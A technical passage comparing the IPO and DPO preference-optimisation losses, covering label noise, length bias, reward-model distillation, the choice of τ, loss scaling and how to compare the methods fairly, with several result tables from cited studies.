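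The published standard deviations are between 1.4 and 2.3 points. DPO made the LLaMA model much worse than before training, and IPO did not. Conservative DPO with ε = 0.3 also avoided most of the damage, while robust DPO did even worse than DPO. This pattern fits the one-label calculation, in which conservative DPO and IPO have finite margins but DPO and robust DPO do not. However, the results come from one training setup, which used the same τ for methods that need different values.

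Vote weighting helped DPO far more than IPO. For LLaMA, it raised DPO's win rate by 9.7 points on Reddit and 22.8 on AlpacaFarm, but changed IPO's by less than one point. Most of DPO's gain may come from having a finite target, whatever its value. IPO's only sizeable gain was 3.9 points for Pythia on Reddit, which is less than twice the published standard deviation of either score.

Reddit votes are also an imperfect guide to preferences, because readers vote on single comments rather than comparing pairs. Cho and colleagues found that IPO's answers were often engaging but unclear, and they suspect this is because Reddit users upvote such comments. If so, counting votes more carefully would not fix the problem, because the voters share that preference.

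### Systematic bias

*One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali, Afsharrad et al., 2025) describes biased data as a mixture of labels that follow the preference developers want to learn and labels that follow a bias. Suppose that 70% of unbiased raters prefer the shorter of two answers, but half of all labels come from a bias that always favours the longer one. The shorter answer then gets 35% of the labels. At τ = 0.1, its optimal margin over the longer answer is −1.5 with IPO and −6.2 with DPO.

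More labels would only make both methods converge more closely on the wrong result. Random flips would have to exceed 50% to reverse this preference, but a bias towards length reverses it at about 29%. A network can also learn to write longer answers to every prompt, which spreads the damage beyond the biased pairs. Lambert lists length bias among the unexpected problems of RLHF. Neither loss can detect the bias, since both depend only on the labels and the margin.

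Afzali and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B on UltraFeedback data in which the preferred answer was much longer in 30% or 50% of the pairs. They used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' answers to 150 prompts with those of the model before preference training. CNRPO is their own method. Lengths are in tokens.

| Method | Win rate, 30% biased | Average length | Win rate, 50% biased | Average length |
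|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.2% | 407 | 35.5% | 418 |
| IPO | 45.2% | 372 | 43.3% | 426 |
| Conservative DPO | 33.5% | 366 | 29.4% | 361 |
| Robust DPO | 57.0% | 450 | 58.3% | 472 |
| CNRPO | 48.9% | 363 | 46.2% | 352 |

IPO had higher win rates than DPO, but it did not resist the bias. Its answers grew by 53 tokens when the biased share rose from 30% to 50%, while DPO's grew by 11. With 150 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about four points, so IPO's lead is weak evidence at best. Robust DPO won most often and wrote the longest answers, possibly because GPT-4 also favoured length.

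In another test, the researchers flipped labels to mark harmful answers as preferred. A reward model scored how harmful each trained model's answers were, and lower scores were better.

| Method | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 15% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3.51 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| IPO | 3.34 | 3.25 | 3.57 |
| Conservative DPO | 3.76 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Robust DPO | 3.38 | 3.60 | 3.96 |
| CNRPO | 2.54 | 2.72 | 2.94 |

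IPO scored slightly better than DPO each time, but neither came close to CNRPO. When the data combined both biases, the scores were 2.50 for IPO, 2.60 for DPO and 2.21 for CNRPO (lower is better).

To do this, CNRPO needs small datasets with many examples of each bias. Developers first use them to train the model to imitate the bias whenever a special trigger appears in the prompt. During the main training, CNRPO measures how strongly the triggered model favours the labelled winner. If the bias already explains the label, the pair has less influence. The method cannot remove a bias for which developers have no examples.

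### Distilling a reward model

Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, bring back the separate reward model that DPO removed. They train it on the preference labels and then fit the policy to its scores with a squared error:

(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − τh)².

Here h is the margin of y₁ over y₂. They point out that IPO is the special case in which the winner's reward is 1 and the loser's is 0, so the target is 1/τ, as for IPO with the winner always listed first. Distillation replaces IPO's single target with a different one for each pair. A reward model that has learned from many similar pairs may rank a mislabelled pair correctly, which gives the policy a target with the right sign.

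A reward model can learn a shared bias as easily as a policy can, so Fisch and colleagues also tried a set of five reward models, trained on data in which the longer answer won between 20% and 80% of the time. For each batch, they trained the policy to match the reward model closest to its implicit reward, with a penalty to keep the policy close to the starting policy.

The researchers tested the methods on Reddit summaries. They used one reward model, the oracle, to relabel all the data and later to evaluate the results. After relabelling, they selected 30,000 pairs so that the longer summary was preferred in a chosen share of them, from 20% to 80%. Every label agreed with the oracle, so only the selection of pairs was misleading.

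The oracle generally favoured longer summaries, so data in which shorter ones usually won was the hardest. On that data, all the distillation methods beat both IPO and DPO by a statistically significant margin, and the set of five reward models generally did best. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best and again beat IPO and DPO.

Tuning does not easily explain these results, since the researchers tried seven values of τ for IPO and seven for the DPO variants. The best τ for IPO was larger when the data favoured shorter summaries. A larger τ limits how much of the bias the policy learns, but also how much else it learns from the labels.

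## The fixed target margin and the scale of the loss

The parameter τ sets how strongly IPO penalises moving away from the reference policy. It also sets the target margin, 1/(2τ), and in most versions of the loss it changes the size of the gradient. Some apparent differences between IPO and DPO may therefore come from how researchers chose τ or wrote the loss.

### What τ controls

A smaller τ gives a larger target. The table shows how much the target multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the other one. The last column assumes that both answers have 100 tokens and that training raises the probability of every token in the preferred answer, and lowers that of every token in the other, by the same factor.

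| τ | Target margin | Odds multiplied by | Change per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.25% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 148 | 2.5% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 28% |

A short run at τ = 0.01 may stop long before the margins reach 50. At a margin of 5, the gradient still has 90% of its starting size, so the penalty has barely slowed the policy. If training ends there, the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far the policy has moved. Developers can check for this by comparing the average margin at the end of training with the target.

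τ has no standard value. The online experiment worked best at τ = 1 (a target of 0.5), while the Pythia models trained with an updated reference policy used 0.01 (a target of 50). *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) used 0.5 (a target of 1) for a Llama 3 model, a value taken from the tuning in the SimPO paper. DPO has the same uncertainty, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists the strength of the KL penalty and the choice of reference policy among the main research questions about that method.

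### One target for clear and doubtful preferences

With one label per pair, IPO uses the same target whether 99% of raters would agree with the label or only 51%. *Margin Adaptive DPO* criticises this. It compares IPO's target, τh = 1/2, with the true gap between the two answers' Bradley–Terry scores. IPO exaggerates the preference when the gap is below 1/2 and understates it when the gap is above 1/2. A gap of 1/2 means about 62% of raters prefer the better answer.

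This criticism is right about a network that memorises individual labels. It is less accurate if the network learns from many similar pairs, because opposing labels then partly cancel. The table compares the two cases with the true gap.

| Raters who prefer A | True gap in scores | IPO's τh, one label for A | IPO's τh, many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 62% | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
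| 80% | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

With many labels, IPO understates every preference, especially clear ones. Its margin is about a ninth of the true gap at 99% agreement and a quarter at 55%. A smaller τ would enlarge all the margins but would still compress clear preferences relative to doubtful ones.

### Adapting the loss to each pair

The method proposed in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, MADPO, goes back to DPO's logistic loss and gives each pair its own weight. It has two stages:

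1. Developers train a reward model on the preference labels and use it to estimate the gap in scores for every pair.
2. They train the policy with DPO, multiplying the loss for each pair by a weight that depends on the estimated gap.

For an estimated gap g in favour of the labelled winner, the weight is σ(cg)/σ(g), where the coefficient c is above 1 for small gaps and below 1 for gaps larger than a chosen threshold. (The paper calls this threshold τ, but it is unrelated to IPO's τ.)

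For example, suppose the reward model estimates a gap of 0.5 in favour of A, and c is 3. A label for A then gets a weight of 1.31, and a label for B gets 0.48. If 62% of labels favour A, as the reward model predicts, the weighted DPO loss has its minimum at τh = 1.5 instead of 0.5, so the policy learns a stronger preference than the raters expressed.

For large gaps, the formula has much less effect than the paper's description suggests. MADPO sets the weight to 1 when the reward model scores the rejected response far above the preferred one, to prevent very large gradients. As a result, the weights can lower the best τh by at most log 2 (about 0.69), so a gap of 8 would still give a target of at least 7.3.

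MADPO also loses IPO's protection against unanimous labels, because multiplying DPO's loss by a positive weight does not give it a minimum.

The paper tested MADPO by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 98,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. Gemini 3 Flash then compared summaries of 1,000 new posts. It saw each pair in both orders, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. The next table gives MADPO's win rate minus its loss rate over five settings for how randomly the models chose tokens. The last opponent, β-DPO, adjusts DPO's τ for each batch.

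| Opponent | MADPO's net win rate |
|---|---|
| IPO | 64.8 to 68.0 points |
| DPO | 30.9 to 35.0 points |
| β-DPO | 2.2 to 11.3 points |

The paper attributes IPO's poor result to its uniform target, but the experiment did not isolate that cause. The researcher tried only 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for τ, which gives IPO targets of 50, 10 and 5. In other experiments, IPO got better results with targets of 0.5 or 1. MADPO also had more settings to tune, and the paper does not list IPO among the models that shared training settings.

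Adapting to each pair may not explain MADPO's lead over DPO either. A version that only strengthened preferences with small gaps beat the untrained model by 80 to 83 points, compared with 42 to 45 for DPO. A version that only weakened preferences with large gaps beat the untrained model by 48 to 52. That fits the calculation above, where the weights barely change the target for large gaps.

The paper's test of gradient stability set the threshold at 7, which corresponds to 99.9% agreement. At that threshold, MADPO strengthens almost every preference, much as DPO would with a smaller τ. Comparing MADPO with DPO over a wider range of τ would show how much the adaptation itself contributes. The paper acknowledges that it tested only one model family and one task.

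### The same pull on good and bad prompts

A reference policy may already give excellent answers to some prompts and poor answers to others. Ideally, training would improve the poor answers and leave the excellent ones alone. Hu and colleagues prove that no loss in a broad family that includes DPO and IPO can do this in general.

The proof uses two prompts with the same level of agreement among raters. A loss that depends only on the margin has the same best margin for both. If that margin is zero, the bad prompt does not improve. Otherwise, training also moves the good prompt away from its ideal answers.

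In the paper that proposes explicit preference optimisation (EXPO) as an alternative, the ideal policy gives each answer with probability proportional to its Bradley–Terry strength. If one of two answers is preferred 80% of the time, the ideal policy gives that answer 80% of the time. The table applies the losses to one prompt where the reference policy already does this and to another where it gives each answer 50% of the time. The last row is EXPO.

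| Policy | Good prompt | Bad prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 80% | 50% |
| IPO, τ = 1 | 84% | 57% |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 99% | 95% |
| DPO, τ = 1 | 94% | 80% |
| EXPO, λ = 0.5 | 80% | 65% |

DPO has the same problem as IPO, so the theorem is no reason to prefer DPO. Whether this is a problem also depends on what counts as ideal. The goal of RLHF is to raise the average reward relative to the reference policy, and by that standard going from 80% to 84% is an improvement.

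One version of EXPO keeps IPO's squared error but applies it to a probability. Let q be the policy's probability of the preferred answer divided by the sum of its probabilities for both answers, and let q_ref be the same quantity for the reference policy. The loss is

(q − [λq_ref + (1 − λ)])²,

with λ between 0 and 1. Averaged over many labels, the best q is a mixture of q_ref and the share of raters who prefer that answer. If the two already agree, q stays where it is. With a single memorised label, however, the good prompt would move from 80% to 90%, so this protection also depends on having many labels or learning from similar pairs.

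Their other objection is that the slope of IPO's loss has no upper limit, because both the target and the reference policy's log-odds can be arbitrarily large, and that this could destabilise training. The target does affect the first step, since the starting gradient is proportional to 1/τ, but the reference policy's log-odds don't, because training normally starts from the reference policy and they cancel out of the margin.

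EXPO's loss always lies between 0 and 1, so it avoids this problem, but its gradient can vanish. If the reference policy favours the rejected answer by 8 in log-odds, EXPO's starting gradient at λ = 0.2 is about 370 times smaller than for a pair with even odds. IPO starts with the same gradient in both cases.

Hu and colleagues report that both versions of EXPO produced better answers than DPO and IPO in tests with Pythia 2.8B on the Helpful and Harmless dataset and on film reviews. These tests compare complete methods, so they do not show whether the uniform pull caused IPO's lower scores.

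### When a perfect fit leaves the wrong answer ahead

IPO's target is a change relative to the reference policy, so the trained policy's final log-odds depend on the reference policy's. Suppose the reference policy favours the rejected answer by 8 in log-odds, which makes it about 3,000 times as likely as the preferred one. At τ = 0.1, a perfect fit adds 5 to the log-odds of the preferred answer. The IPO loss is then zero, but the trained policy still favours the rejected answer by 3 in log-odds, or about 20 to 1.

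*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* proves this in general. If the reference policy favours the rejected answer by a difference of more than 1/(2τ), a policy with zero IPO loss must rank the pair wrongly. If the difference is smaller, a low enough loss guarantees the correct ranking. For a difference of 3 at τ = 0.1, the loss has to fall from 25 to 4. Correcting a difference of 8 requires a τ below 0.0625.

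DPO has no such barrier when a pair has one label, since its margin can keep growing. In practice, it rarely corrects the ranking either. The same study trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on the Helpful and Harmless dataset. In the Pythia run it describes in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs when the validation loss was lowest. Later training corrected more of them, but by then the model was overfitting.

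The differences in real data can be much larger than 8. In one training pair, Pythia 2.8B initially favoured the rejected answer by 457.6. IPO could reverse this preference only with a τ below about 0.0011, which would also set a target above 450 for every other pair.

That example also shows why a wrong ranking isn't always a fault in the model. The preferred answer was a long paragraph about choosing a VPN service, and the rejected answer was "You're welcome." Any particular long paragraph is extremely improbable because its probability is the product of many token probabilities. A good model could easily give "You're welcome" a higher probability than that specific paragraph and still write helpful paragraphs most of the time.

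The study does not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. It found that accuracy and win rate rose together early in DPO training, but win rate later fell while accuracy kept improving. Forcing every pair into the right order could therefore make the answers worse.

As one remedy, the study suggests giving IPO a separate target for each pair, based on the reference policy's log-odds. In the example above, a target of 13 would leave the preferred answer ahead by 5. But if every pair had to end with the same log-odds, the reference policy would drop out of the loss, and IPO would lose the regularisation that Azar and colleagues designed it to provide.

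### The factor in front of the square

The factor in front of the squared error in the IPO loss varies between papers and programs. *Margin Adaptive DPO* and Hu and colleagues give Azar and colleagues' loss with no factor. The code for *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* in effect multiplies it by τ. Writing the loss as (τh − 1/2)² is equivalent to using a factor of τ². All three versions have their minimum at h = 1/(2τ), but their gradients differ. The table shows their values at τ = 0.1, with DPO for comparison.

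| Loss | Value at the start | Size of the first coefficient | Largest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ(h − 1/(2τ))² | 2.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| (h − 1/(2τ))² | 25 | 10 | 2 |
| (τh − 1/2)² | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

With plain gradient descent, the size of each step is proportional to the coefficient, so at the same learning rate, the version without a factor takes steps 100 times as large as the version with τ². A learning rate that suits one version could make another diverge or barely learn.

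The factor also affects a search for the best τ. Lowering τ from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the first step by 100 if there is no factor, leaves it unchanged if the factor is τ, and divides it by 100 if the factor is τ². A developer who keeps the learning rate fixed during the search may be tuning the step size without realising it.

Most language-model training uses Adam or a variant, which largely removes this problem. Adam divides by the recent size of the gradients, so a constant factor cancels. There are at least three exceptions.

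Many training programs clip the gradient before passing it to Adam, shrinking it whenever its length exceeds a limit, often 1. If the margin's gradient has a length of 2, the first IPO gradient has a length of 20 if the loss is unscaled and 0.2 if it is multiplied by τ². Clipping at 1 reduces the first to 1 and doesn't change the second. If nearly every batch is clipped, batches with large errors count no more than batches with small ones, and Adam cannot restore the difference.

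If developers add a fine-tuning term to the IPO loss, the factor changes the balance between the two terms by up to 100 times at τ = 0.1. Adam does not undo this change because it rescales only their combined gradient.

Adam adds a small constant, ε, to the quantity it divides by. *Margin Adaptive DPO* used an ε of 0.00001 and trained a small set of added parameters, roughly 80 million as calculated from its settings. If the margin's gradient has a length of 1 and is spread evenly over these parameters, multiplying the loss by τ² makes a typical component of the loss's gradient about 0.00001, so ε roughly halves the update. Without that factor, the components are 100 times larger and ε has little effect.

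Mixing two versions of the formula is a more serious error, because it moves the minimum. If a program combines the scaled margin τh with the unscaled target 1/(2τ), the loss becomes

(τh − 1/(2τ))²,

which has its minimum at h = 1/(2τ²). At τ = 0.1 the target is then 50 instead of 5, the same as for a correct formula with τ = 0.01. Neither Adam nor a different learning rate can fix this.

### Adding or averaging over tokens

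IPO's derivation uses the probabilities of whole answers, so each answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. Some implementations divide that sum by the number of tokens. The target then applies to the average change per token, which is a very different requirement.

The next table shows both conventions for pairs of equally long answers at τ = 0.1. The change per token is the average increase in log-probability for the preferred answer plus the average decrease for the other answer.

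| Tokens in each answer | Change per token, sum | Total margin, sum | Change per token, average | Total margin, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 5 | 5 | 500 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

If the log-ratios are summed over tokens, a short answer must change much more per token than a long one to reach the same target. If they are averaged, the average change per token is the same at any length, so the total margin grows with length. For answers of 100 tokens, averaging at τ = 0.1 sets the same total target as summing at τ = 0.001.

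A target of 5 per token is also hard to reach by making the preferred answer more likely. If its tokens start with an average log-probability of −1, that average can rise by at most 1, because no probability can exceed 100%, so at least 4 must come from making the rejected answer less likely, by a factor of about 55 per token. A τ that works with sums is therefore likely to be far too small with averages.

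If the preferred answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 50, averaging gives each token of the rejected answer four times as much influence on the margin as each token of the preferred one. The log Z term also no longer cancels, because averaging divides it by 200 for one answer and by 50 for the other. The proof that IPO finds the policy that maximises win rate minus the penalty therefore does not cover the averaged loss.

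Averaging is intuitively appealing because it stops length from dominating the comparison. Zephyr-7B-DPO, for example, ranked 42% of pairs correctly in one dataset using whole-answer probabilities and 54% using length-adjusted ones. But models still generate text from ordinary probabilities, and *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* warns that the adjusted figure may mean little in practice because it is unclear how to generate answers from length-adjusted probabilities.

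Hugging Face's TRL, a widely used open-source library for this kind of training, originally summed the log-probabilities in its IPO loss. Hugging Face switched to averaging them in early 2024 after consulting the researchers behind IPO. Results from before and after that change come from different losses, even when τ is the same. Anyone reusing a published τ needs to know whether the code summed or averaged.

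### What a fair comparison with DPO requires

A comparison of IPO and DPO should use the same starting model, reference policy, preference pairs, number of training steps and rule for choosing which checkpoint to evaluate. It should also state whether each loss sums or averages over tokens.

A comparison of IPO and DPO should not require both methods to use the same τ, because at the same value IPO keeps the model much closer to the reference model than DPO does. Trying the same short list of values for both can also make the comparison unfair if the list covers good settings for only one of them.

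The best learning rate could also easily differ between IPO and DPO. Adam removes most of the difference in scale, but the two gradients still change differently as the margins grow. Afzali and colleagues trained all their methods for three epochs at the same rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶. A better comparison would give each method the same number of trial runs and let it use its own best τ and learning rate.

Even then, one method may score higher only because its policy moved further from the reference policy. Plotting quality against KL divergence, as Tang and colleagues did, separates the effect of the loss from the effect of distance.

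To test whether IPO has lower variance, researchers would also need to repeat each tuned run with several seeds, and with newly collected labels if the claim is about sensitivity to labels. They should report the spread alongside the average improvement.

The training loss is a poor guide to how steady training is. Suppose a pair's margin oscillates between 4 and 6 at τ = 0.1. The DPO loss varies by about 0.08. The IPO loss varies by 1 if it is unscaled, by 0.1 if it is multiplied by τ, and by 0.01 if it is multiplied by τ². IPO's loss curve can therefore look 13 times rougher than DPO's or 8 times smoother, although the policy behaves the same way in every case.
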